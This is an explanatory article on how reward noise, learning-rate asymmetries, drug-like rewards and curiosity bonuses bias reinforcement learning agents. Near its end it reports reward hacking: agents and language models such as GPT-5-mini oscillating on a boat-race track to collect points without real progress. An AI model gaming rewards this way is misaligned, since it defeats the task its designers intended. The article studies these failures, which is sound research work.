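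The preference for steady rewards seems to hold under weaker conditions than the mathematical result assumes. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan's agents still favoured the steady action when the risky payoffs were asymmetric. When every action's payoffs varied, the agents preferred the less variable actions but did not choose them exclusively.

If the risky action has a strictly higher average, an ε-greedy agent with this kind of exploration will eventually settle on it, but this can take a very long time. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a steady payoff of 0 against a risky one spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, which averages 0.1, and the agents avoided the risky action for a long initial period. The exploration rate of 1/t helps explain the delay. Over a million rounds it produces only about 14 random choices. With the three actions in this simulation, about five of those would fall on the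 risky one, which may be too few to correct a low early estimate of its payoff.

The first correction divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. If the agent chooses the risky action with probability π, its payoffs now add π × σ²/π = σ² to the variance of the running total each round, whatever π is. The total moves equally fast above and below zero, so the agent ends up choosing each action half the time. The proof covers only two actions, one of them steady, with payoffs measured relative to the steady one. It also requires exploration to decline more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed when exploration fell as 1/t or when there was a third, worse action.

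Haupt and Narayanan found that dividing by π itself, which statisticians do to remove sampling bias, makes the agent risk-seeking even though its estimate of each reward is unbiased. The total then moves fastest when the risky action looks worse, so it soon rises back above zero. In the coin example with ε = 0.1, the chance that the coin lever looks better would rise from 19% to 81%.

Their other correction adds a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to an action's average reward, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66, while one tried 990 times gets 0.17, so an abandoned action becomes attractive again. If ρ is large enough, the agent is risk-neutral among any number of actions with equal average rewards. In simulations, ρ = 2 worked well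 and ρ = 0.02 was too small.

### Fewer samples are enough

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that this bias arises even if an agent never abandons an option but samples it less after bad results. In the paper's example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws ten more if their average is above zero and one more otherwise, then averages all the payoffs. The expected final average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

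The bias arises because later draws dilute a high first average more than a low one. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more draws, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more draw. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so payoffs with five times the standard deviation give an expected average of −0.705. It fades as the total number of samples grows. Denrell also proved that the same bias affects learners who weight recent payoffs more heavily, including those that use the update rule with a fixed α.

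Even among ideal Bayesian learners, most end up with beliefs below the prior mean when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed. A minority end up far enough above it to keep the average belief correct.

The theorem also implies that a learner that samples an option more after bad results will tend to overestimate it, because later draws dilute its early losses more than its early wins. An agent that plays a game more after losing would therefore tend to overestimate the game's value, even though it averages its results accurately.

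### The boring areas trap

In these examples the agents mostly choose between equal averages. With a fixed learning rate, an agent can abandon a much better option too, because its estimates never stop fluctuating. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* calls the result the boring areas trap. The algorithm there is Q-learning, which stores a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and updates it by

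Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′.

In the main experiment, one lever always gave a reward of 0, and the other gave an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. All 100 agents strongly preferred the better lever at first, and their exploration slowly declined. They all eventually switched to the lever that gave 0 and never switched back.

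A simplified calculation that ignores future rewards shows how this can happen. With the experiment's α of 0.05, the estimate for the better lever fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. It is below zero about 0.6% of the time, so a run of bad luck will probably take it there within a few thousand pulls. The agent then switches to the worthless lever, whose estimate stays at 0 because its reward is always exactly 0. Since that estimate never falls, the agent can return to the better lever only by exploring.

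Under the full Q-learning rule, these agents should have been less likely to fall into the trap. With γ = 0.95, the better lever's estimate would be about 20 and would fluctuate by only about 1.8, so it should almost never fall to zero. The reported result fits the simplified calculation much more closely, possibly because of how the researchers programmed the game. The trap can still occur wherever estimates fluctuate by more than the gap between options.

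An agent looks compulsive when it pulls a worthless lever thousands of times even though a good one is available, but it does so because the worthless lever's reward never varies.

A smaller learning rate makes the trap rarer. With α = 0.01, the estimate in the simplified calculation would fluctuate by only 0.18, but the agent would also learn more slowly. The researchers instead added zero-mean random noise to the less variable rewards until all rewards had about the same spread. Most agents then chose the better lever. Adding noise to the less variable rewards also made a DQN agent drive for longer in a driving simulator, while adding equal noise to all rewards made it drive for less time.

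*Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021) suggests a further problem for neural networks. A value network learns by reducing its squared prediction error. Once it has learned the average reward perfectly, the remaining error equals the reward's variance, which can fall further only if the agent moves to a steadier and possibly worse option. Vivanti demonstrated this difference in errors in the two-lever game, without a network. But training normally adjusts a network's predictions for data the agent has already collected, and doesn't directly push the agent toward data that is easier to predict. The point is more useful as a warning that prediction error and reward can fall together.

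### When noise makes a state look better

Q-learning is also biased towards noise because its update uses the highest of several estimates. If every estimate is somewhat wrong, the highest is likely to be too high, an error called maximisation bias.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) tested maximization bias on a standard textbook example. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with eight actions, each of which pays −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1 and then ends the episode. The agent should always go right, but random exploration (ε = 0.1) sends it left 5% of the time. Q-learning at first overestimated the value of going left, and after 500 episodes it still went left almost twice as often as exploration alone would cause.

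If the agent has tried each of the eight actions once, the highest of the eight rewards will be about +1.32 on average. The second state then appears highly rewarding, although every action in it has a negative expected reward. If the agent tried all eight actions equally often, the highest sample average would be expected to fall to about 0.18 after 25 tries of each action and 0.04 after 100, and to turn negative only after about 200.

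The experiment used a fixed learning rate of 0.1, so the individual estimates never settled completely. The bias still fades because the agent mostly picks the action that looks best, which corrects estimates that are too high. Estimates that are too low stay low, but they don't affect the maximum. The hot stove effect therefore works against maximisation bias here. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) proves separate limits on how slowly overestimates and underestimates shrink, and the limit for overestimates can be looser. These are worst-case limits, so overestimates need not last longer in every run.

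An agent therefore tends to avoid an action whose own reward is noisy, but noise in the choices that follow an action can lead the agent to prefer it.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two tables of estimates, A and B, which learn from different experiences. Table A picks the best-looking next action and table B supplies its value:

r + γ Q_B(s′, argmax Q_A(s′, a′))

The agent also makes the same update with the tables swapped. A lucky streak may make an action look best in table A, but that streak isn't included in table B's values. In the eight-action example, table B's value for the chosen action should average about −0.1 whichever action is picked using table A. Waltz and Okhrin found that double Q-learning went left about 6% of the time after 500 episodes. Their method averages all the estimates that a statistical test can't distinguish from the highest one, and with a strict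 enough test, it went left close to the ideal 5% of the time.

Double Q-learning can underestimate when the actions differ in value, because table A sometimes picks a worse one. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can be harmful, using two versions of almost the same example. In one, the eight actions averaged +0.1, so going left was correct. Ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning settled on a worse one. In the other, they averaged −0.1, and all the methods found the best policy, with double Q-learning the fastest. Overestimation in effect makes the agent explore noisy places, which helps if those places are good.

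The bias can become very large when an agent moves through many noisy states. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) used a grid of nine squares in which each step gave a random reward of −12 or +10, averaging −1, and reaching the goal gave 5. The starting square was worth 0.36 under the best policy. Q-learning estimated its value at 14.75, and double Q-learning estimated it at about −7. Using a small fixed learning rate in ordinary Q-learning left an error of about 0.1, and replacing each reward with a moving average left an error of −1.4. Both changes also increased the reward the agents collected.

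Agents can also overestimate values when rewards aren't random. In a pole-balancing game with predictable rewards, a DQN agent overestimated a value of about 181 by roughly 1,459. Neural networks make approximation errors, and taking the maximum over their estimates favors the ones that are too high. Overvaluation in a deep agent is therefore not evidence that random rewards caused it.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

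More data usually weakens maximisation bias. A different change to the update rule creates a preference for random reward that more data doesn't remove. Suppose the agent uses a learning rate α₊ when the reward is better than expected and α₋ when it is worse. For a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, a win raises the estimate V by α₊(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by α₋V. These changes balance on average when

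pα₊(1 − V) = (1 − p)α₋V

which gives

V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

With α₊ = 0.2, α₋ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the estimate for the coin lever settles around 0.67, although its average reward is 0.5. If the two learning rates are swapped, the estimate settles around 0.33. The estimate for a steady reward of 0.5 converges to 0.5 in both cases, because its prediction errors shrink to zero.

If an agent with the first pair of rates kept sampling both options, it would therefore tend to choose the coin lever over a certain 0.6, losing 0.1 on average each time. This fits the definition of compulsive pursuit, and the reward's variance causes it. The overestimate is larger relative to the true value when jackpots are rare. A lever that pays 10 on one pull in ten averages 1, but the agent would estimate its value at 1.82.

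The hot stove effect can still undo the preference for the random option. Two losses in a row lower the coin lever's estimate from 0.67 to 0.54, and an agent that never explored would then switch to the certain reward of 0.6 and stay there. The preference lasts only if the agent keeps sampling the random option.

Unequal learning rates can create a strong preference for random rewards while only slightly slowing extinction once rewards stop. Under the plain rule, the lever that gave a reward of 2 half the time and the lever that gave 1 every time both take about 22 unrewarded presses to extinguish. With α₊ = 0.2 and α₋ = 0.1, the first takes about 25 and the second still takes 22.

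These results go beyond coin flips. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that unequal weights on good and bad surprises lead to an expectile, the value at which the weighted surprises above and below it balance. With equal weights, the expectile is the ordinary mean. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to tasks with many steps by passing each prediction error through a curve before the agent learns from it. A curve that magnifies good surprises relative to bad ones makes the agent risk-seeking, and the opposite curve makes it risk-averse. The paper also proves that this version of Q-learning converges, so the agent reliably settles on its distorted values.

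*Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) applies the opposite asymmetry to depression, because weighting bad surprises more heavily produces pessimistic values whenever the environment is at all unpredictable. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* obtains varying risk preferences without requiring different learning rates, using a model that represents rewards on a curved scale.

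Designers of artificial agents can avoid this bias by using equal learning rates for good and bad surprises, but people and animals may not have equal rates. Several studies have found that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, a tendency psychologists call positivity bias. Positivity bias is easy to confuse with perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcome. An agent with positivity bias repeats a gamble because it overestimates the gamble's value, while a perseverating agent would repeat a steady choice just as readily.

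*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) simulated evolution to compare positivity bias, which means learning more from good surprises than bad ones, with perseveration, the tendency to repeat choices. Each of 1,000 agents had its own learning rates and tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and the most accurate agents left more descendants over 200 generations. When the two options gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time, every run ended with a positivity bias, whatever the starting population. The share of runs that ended with perseveration ranged from none to all, depending on the starting population. When the options gave a reward 45% and 95% of the time, evolution favoured learning more from bad surprises in most runs.

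The equilibrium formula helps explain why unequal learning rates can be useful. For options rewarded 10% and 20% of the time, doubling α₊ relative to α₋ gives values of 0.18 and 0.33. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15, which makes the better option easier to identify. For options rewarded 80% and 90% of the time, doubling α₋ relative to α₊ widens the gap by the same amount. *Learning From Success or Failure?* cites a proof of this kind of advantage but cautions that the proof describes settled values, whereas performance in a real task also depends on what happens while the agent is still learning.

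A positivity bias may also protect an agent from the hot stove effect. In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) let simulated agents evolve on sets of four gambling tasks. When the riskier option was better in at least one task, agents evolved on average to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, mainly because their learning rate for bad surprises fell. A bad outcome was then less likely to make them abandon a risky option that was worth choosing. The result held when perseveration could also evolve.

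Some of the human evidence for a positivity bias may be a statistical artefact. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) generated choices from an unbiased Bayesian learner, whose learning rate naturally falls as it gains experience. It then fitted a model with constant learning rates to those choices and found different rates for good and bad surprises. Such a fit therefore doesn't by itself show that a person or a program has a positivity bias.

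### From small learners to large networks

In small learners, the direction of the effect depends on the algorithm:

| Feature of the algorithm | Effect on choice | Does more data remove it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling an option less after bad results | Away from variable reward | The estimates improve, but a preference between equal averages can last | Optimism about rarely tried options, or reweighting |
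| Fixed learning rate with a steady, poor alternative | Away from variable reward | No | A smaller learning rate, more exploration, or noise on the steady reward |
| Taking the maximum of noisy estimates | Towards states with noisy choices | Usually | Double Q-learning, or averaging rewards |
| Learning more from good surprises | Towards variable reward | No | Equal learning rates |
| Learning more from bad surprises | Away from variable reward | No | Equal learning rates |

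The results in the table don't reliably predict how a large neural network will behave. Most of them assume that the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each action, so a bad draw from one option doesn't change the estimates of the others. In a network, the options share weights, and data about one can correct or distort the estimate of another. The theorems also often assume endless learning with fixed reward probabilities, while real training stops after a limited time and the agent's situation changes during it. Algorithms that adjust a policy directly may not take a maximum over value estimates. Some trained language models prefer low-variance gambles in betting tests, but the hot stove effect is only one possible cause.

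Experiments can test the effect of reward variance in cases the proofs don't cover, provided they change nothing else. Lan and colleagues did this in Mountain Car, a task in which an agent must drive out of a valley in as few steps as possible. Each step gave an average reward of −1, and the researchers varied only the spread around that average. With little noise, the four algorithms they tested performed about equally well. As the noise increased, ordinary and double Q-learning became much less stable than the researchers' own Maxmin method, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. At a standard deviation of 50, ordinary Q-learning still failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps after 1,000 episodes of training.

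An agent that wandered the valley for 5,000 steps, losing an average of one point per step, may not have learned where the goal was. The rewards were so noisy that estimating the average reward of a single step to within half a point would take about 10,000 samples. Every step carried the same noise, so no part of the valley offered a better gamble than any other, even though the agent might seem to be compulsively pursuing the occasional large reward.

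## Simulations of agents with drug-like rewards

In the learning rules described so far, an agent's value estimate stops rising once its good and bad surprises balance. A drug might keep it rising. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to carry a signal much like the prediction error, and cocaine raises dopamine directly. Each dose could therefore register as better than expected, however many doses came before. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) modeled this with a small change to the update rule. Later researchers simulated drugs more simply, as large or endlessly repeatable rewards for artificial agents.

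### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Redish's version of the ordinary prediction error, δ, discounts the reward r as well as the value of the next state, s′:

δ = γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s)

If s′ brings a drug, the error becomes

δ = max{γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities.

The second quantity keeps the error from ever falling below D, so the surge cannot be canceled and the estimate keeps rising. If the rule only added D to the ordinary error, D would act like a slightly bigger reward, and the estimate would settle a little higher.

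Redish's simulations used r = 1 and D = 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and, for simplicity, ignore discounting and anything that happens after the reward. The first ordinary reward raises the estimate from 0 to 0.1, and the first drug reward raises it to 0.1025. The two then develop as follows:

| Rewards received | Ordinary reward: value | Ordinary reward: next error | Drug: value | Drug: next error |
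|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.195 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.349 | 0.668 | 0.357 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.037 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.162 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.162 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 3.412 | 0.025 |

For the first few dozen rewards, the agent values the drug almost the same as the ordinary reward. After that, every dose adds another 0.0025 to the drug's estimated value. By the 436th dose, the agent values the drug more than an ordinary reward twice its size, and choosing the drug over that larger reward lowers the agent's return. This is compulsive pursuit in the strict sense, and it develops without any change in the drug or in the agent's sensitivity to it.

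In Redish's simulations, the agent chose between a path to the drug and a path to an ordinary reward. It chose the drug more often later in training, but less often when the ordinary reward was larger. As costs rose, the number of drug choices fell about half as steeply as the number of choices of an ordinary reward.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. One variant of the model multiplied all rewards and surges by 0.99ⁿ after n doses, which kept every value finite. In the example above, the increments from the surge would then total at most 0.25.

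The model explains the pursuit of a drug better than it explains persistence after the drug is gone. Without the drug, the ordinary rule applies again and the estimate decays. If the estimate starts at 3.412 and the alternative is worth 0.1, the agent would quit after 34 unrewarded attempts. That is only 12 more than after an ordinary reward, even though the starting estimate is more than three times as high.

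This effect does not depend on randomness, and randomness could even remove it. Suppose the drug caused a surge of 0.05 on a random half of occasions and none on the rest, which keeps the average at 0.025. Redish's rule becomes the ordinary one when there is no surge, so those occasions would pull an inflated estimate back towards 1, and the estimate would hover around 1.05 instead of growing. If the surge always occurred but varied between 0.01 and 0.04, the estimate would grow as fast on average as it does with a steady surge.

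*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports that animal tests gave the model mixed support. In a 2010 experiment, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicted that the remaining lever would keep gaining value, but the results didn't fit.

Another test used blocking. If one signal already predicts food, animals learn little about a second signal added beside it, because no prediction error is left to learn from. Under the model, a drug always leaves an error, so it should prevent blocking. But a 2007 study found blocking with a drug. In a 2014 study, most rats showed blocking with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, although they showed normal blocking with food. The model may therefore describe a susceptible minority.

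It also doesn't apply directly to gambling, which involves no drug. Redish's review adds that gambling models based on the certainty of payouts have failed to explain common features of gamblers, such as a past big win or a belief that they can control chance.

### A drug fruit in the game of Snake

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, included an early drug-like item for artificial agents. In one of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. It can drink whisky on the way for 5 points, but it then acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold.

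Whether this traps an agent depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will make the best choices afterwards, so it treats the whisky as a gain of 5 points with no later loss. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the choices the agent actually makes, including the random ones, so it can learn that drinking leads to poor results. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) presented the task as text to four language models, and all of them scored near the estimated maximum without any training on it.

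Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a drug fruit to the game of Snake. In the standard game, the player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one square longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. The drug fruit gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake grow by u squares, which made the rest of the game harder.

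The simulated drug is an ordinary reward whose value Q-learning can learn correctly. Redish's model inspired the researchers, but their learning rule lacks its drug term that learning can't cancel, so the experiment doesn't test Redish's mechanism.

They first derived a condition under which the agent would prefer the drug. Let R be the reward for a seed, and let V be the value of the agent's position after eating one. Eating the drug leads to a worse position, worth V/l, where l is greater than 1. The agent prefers the drug if

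kR + γV/l > R + γV

which rearranges to

V < (k − 1)R / (γ(1 − 1/l))

The largest total a player can earn from seeds comes from filling the whole grid with the snake. On an n × n grid with a snake of starting length L₀, that total is R(n² − L₀). If the inequality holds even for that value of V, it holds for every smaller one. Since 1 − 1/l is less than 1, it is enough that

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

The researchers also required k to be less than u, so that filling the grid by eating drugs would earn less than filling it with seeds.

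The researchers used an 8 × 8 grid, a starting length of 4, γ = 0.9 and 20 points per seed. In the baseline experiment, the drug gave no reward and no growth. The second experiment used k = 1.5 and u = 4, and the third used k = 6 and u = 8, which the researchers said satisfied both conditions. But the third experiment did not come close to meeting the main condition. With k = 6, the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 60.

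To meet it, k would have to exceed 55, and u would have to be even larger. A single drug fruit would then lengthen the snake from 4 squares to at least 60 on a 64-square grid, leaving almost no room to move.

The agent may still take the drug if the condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also much stricter than it needs to be, because it ignores discounting. If seeds were typically five moves apart, all future seeds together would be worth only about 32 points to an agent with γ = 0.9, not the 1,200 points used in the condition. Any k above about 2.4 would then make the drug attractive. An agent that took the drug could be maximising its discounted reward, even if it earned fewer points over the whole game.

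The researchers trained agents 20 times in each experiment, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then ran 100 test games. The baseline agents scored significantly higher than the agents in both drug experiments, whose scores settled at a lower level. The agents with the drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

Those results are weak evidence of compulsive pursuit. In the third experiment a drug was worth six seeds, so an agent fixated on immediate reward should have eaten many more drugs than seeds. A simpler possible explanation for the lower scores is that every drug makes the snake much longer, which makes the game harder to survive and gives the agent many more situations to learn about. Behzadan and colleagues themselves suggest that the agents got stuck in a mediocre policy and that better exploration could fix this.

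The baseline can't show how much of the loss came from the drug's reward and how much from the snake's growth, because it removed both. Testing an agent whose drug made the snake longer but gave no points would isolate the effect of growth. The fruits appeared in random places, but each kind always gave the same reward, so the experiment did not vary the randomness of reward.

### A tile that pays on every visit

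Prasad's grid, where the drug tile paid the same bonus on every visit and the goal paid only once, tests repeatability more directly. The agent saw the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in limited steps. After 600,000 training steps, each agent played 40 test episodes. The table gives averages over ten seeds:

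| Drug bonus | Share of time on the drug tile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | ±0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | ±0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | ±0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | ±0.17 |

The response looks more like a threshold near 0.05 than the graded response Prasad describes. The wide interval at 0.05 suggests that the agent spent nearly all its time on the tile in some seeds and hardly any in others. An average of 50% may therefore describe few individual agents.

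In a three-dimensional version of the task, such agents can earn a lot of the reward they were trained on. Episodes lasted at most 250 steps, the goal gave 1 point, and the drug gave its bonus on every step of contact. When the bonus was 0.1, the agents spent 63% of their time at the drug according to Prasad's main results, but 79% according to the appendix. At those rates, a full episode would yield about 16 to 20 points of bonus, far more than the goal. Redish's agent, by contrast, ends up choosing the smaller reward.

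The study included four control agents. One was standard PPO. Another used PPO with a network that received six extra measurements, such as the distance to the goal and the share of threats out of view. A third received random numbers in place of those measurements, and a fourth received a bonus for novelty through random network distillation. None of them developed the disorders Prasad was modelling, but Prasad reports these comparisons only for grids with obstacles or lava. For the drug grid, the relevant comparison is a standard agent without the drug tile's bonus, and that agent spent no time on the tile.

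Prasad continued training agents that had been trained with the largest bonus, using five seeds for each condition. The agents spent 68% of their time on the tile when the bonus remained and none when it was removed.

Agents that had learned to avoid a risky route because of an added penalty mostly kept avoiding it after the penalty ended, choosing it only 20% of the time. The drug agents had kept visiting the tile and so learned that it was no longer rewarding, but the avoidant agents never went back to learn that the risky route was safe, another example of the hot stove effect. Offering them a reward for reaching the risky route didn't help, since they never went there to collect it. Prasad instead penalised the safe route and slowly reduced that penalty to zero. The agents then chose the risky route 93% of the time, even after that penalty was gone.

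Persistence in these agents thus depended on whether they kept getting new evidence, not just on how strong the original reward had been. But the drug agents also needed further training to recover. Their observations don't include the bonus, so an agent with fixed weights would presumably keep visiting the tile indefinitely after the bonus stopped. Removing a faulty reward after training has finished would therefore probably not eliminate the behaviour.

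A stricter test would separate a habit from a choice made for its outcome. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to do this with outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an agent to obtain an outcome, makes that outcome worthless, and then tests the agent without feedback so that it can't relearn. A goal-directed agent stops, while a habitual one continues. The paper also proposes comparing short with long training and checking whether the agent can still predict which outcome each action brings. Prasad's removal experiment can't make this distinction because the agents were learning throughout it.

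### Making repeated rewards smaller

Prasad's experiment on checking was meant to imitate a person who repeatedly checks that a door is locked. The first design penalised the agent for being uncertain, but this made it check less. The second gave it a fixed bonus each time it returned to a checkpoint. Below a certain bonus size, the agent ignored the bonus and completed its task. Above that size, it circled back to the checkpoint endlessly and its success rate fell to zero. There was no intermediate behaviour, so a small reduction in the bonus could stop the endless checking.

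A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 point and each check delays it by four steps. With γ = 0.99, the delay lowers the goal's discounted value by about 0.04 points. A fixed bonus of 0.03 is too small to make up for this. A fixed bonus of 0.1 is large enough, and because the agent faces the same choice after each check, it has no reason to stop.

In the third design, the bonus halved at every return within an episode. If the first bonus is ε, the total is

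ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε/(1 − 1/2) = 2ε

With a first bonus of 0.4, the agent would receive 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 on its first five checks, for a total of 0.775. The total could never exceed 0.8, however many checks it made. In the calculation above, the agent should stop after the fourth check, because the fifth bonus is smaller than the loss from the delay. Doubling the first bonus would make one more check worthwhile, so the response becomes gradual instead of all-or-nothing.

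The agents behaved roughly this way. In a grid with a gap between lava squares, the checking rate was 0.00 with a first bonus of 0.1, and rose to 0.16, 0.26 and 0.29 with first bonuses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The agents kept succeeding at their task with every first bonus except the largest, which is also the only one where the maximum total bonus, 1.2, exceeds the 1 point for reaching the goal.

More generally, if the first payment is ε and each later payment is λ times the one before, the total can't exceed ε/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 the limit would be 10ε, so a designer who wants to protect a task has to choose the first payment and the rate of decline together. The limit holds only if the agent can't reset the count or refill the reward. In Prasad's design, the count restarted with each episode.

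Another solution is to take the bonus back when the agent undoes its progress. The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* doesn't do this. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth across one tile. The reward isn't "potential-shaped", meaning that it doesn't equal the change in a score attached to each state. If it were, and there were no discounting, moving forward might earn 3 points and moving back would lose them, so stepping back and forth would earn no net reward. A complete lap would also earn no net reward, because it ends where it began, unless the score counted laps as well as position.

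Language models can fall into the same loop without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao found that, in a game with entirely predictable points, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares and continued even after describing the oscillation in its written reasoning. Its average score for real progress was 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4. The prompts didn't describe the goal. Telling a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its score from −9.1 to 22.0, so some of the looping was due to the unclear task.

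### Adding chance to a drug-like reward

Unlike language models, simulated agents that never learned from text can't be copying descriptions of addicts. Simulations also let researchers compare identical agents with different histories. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, including seven of agents that learn by trial and error. Five of the seven fully met the review's standard for showing that an agent's history had changed its abilities or behaviour, but none fully met its standard for showing that the change matched one theory of a human disorder better than rival theories. A simulated agent that stays on a drug tile therefore shows that a particular reward can cause this behaviour, but not that human addiction works the same way.

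The drug-like rewards above also don't show what randomness does, because each was the same every time. Redish's surge could not be cancelled, the Snake drug gave a large reward but harmed later play, and Prasad's bonus could be repeated endlessly. These simulations show that compulsive pursuit doesn't require random reward, but they leave open whether randomness would make it more likely.

Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment that isolated the agent's control over its rewards. Pairs of identical small language models performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model in each pair received rewards that depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. A similar comparison would isolate randomness. In Prasad's grid, one group of agents could receive a bonus of 0.05 on every visit to the tile, and another could receive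 0.5 on a random tenth of visits. The average bonus per visit would be the same, so the same policy would have the highest expected reward in both groups.

The random bonus might capture fewer agents, because most early visits would give no reward and they might stop exploring the tile. It might instead capture more, if an early reward of 0.5 changed the policy sharply. The comparison would need many more than ten seeds. If the steady bonus captured half the agents and the random one captured three-quarters, an experimenter would need about 58 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

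## Experiments with curiosity rewards and random signals

Prasad's drug tile kept attracting agents because it gave them a bonus on every visit. A curiosity reward can create the same incentive at a source of noise without the designer intending it. Randomness does cause the pursuit in that case, but it is in what the agent observes, not in the reward it receives.

Designers add curiosity rewards because the rewards in many tasks are too rare for an agent to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Most agents that also received a bonus for surprising observations learned to reach it every time.

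An agent can learn to play a game from the bonus alone, without receiving the game's score as a reward. In 75% of the Atari video games tested, agents trained only on one version of the bonus scored higher than random play. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing brings back the familiar opening screen, so the agents learned to keep the ball in play.

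### Why noise keeps paying

The bonus is the squared error of the agent's prediction:

bonus = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action and φ(x′) is a numerical summary of the next observation. The function f is a neural network that predicts this summary and keeps learning as the agent explores. A familiar place should become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent explores elsewhere.

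Suppose the agent watches a single pixel that is either 0 or 1, and predicts it with a number q. If the pixel is always 1, the squared error is (1 − q)². An agent that starts at q = 0.5 and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome has an error of 0.25 on the first visit, 0.030 after ten visits and 0.004 after twenty. If a coin flip sets the pixel each time, the expected error is

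½(1 − q)² + ½q² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

No prediction can bring the average squared error for a perfectly random pixel below 0.25. The best prediction, q = 0.5, has an error of exactly 0.25 whether the pixel turns out to be 0 or 1, so the bonus for watching the pixel stays constant. Unlike optimism about rarely tried actions, this bonus doesn't fade with repeated tries.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a general version of this for agents with ideal Bayesian predictions. If surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it saw, then

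expected surprise = expected information gain + remaining randomness

A trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss gives one bit of surprise, which is also one bit of information about the coin, and later tosses give neither. A fair coin gives one bit of surprise on every toss but no information about the coin. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore receives as much reward for the thousandth toss of the fair coin as for the first toss of the trick coin.

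Researchers call the first term reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, because more data removes it. The second is irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which remains however much the agent learns.

### The noisy TV experiment

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error in 1991. It soon became apparent that random signals could hold such an agent's attention indefinitely, because it keeps earning reward for failing to predict them. This later became known as the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

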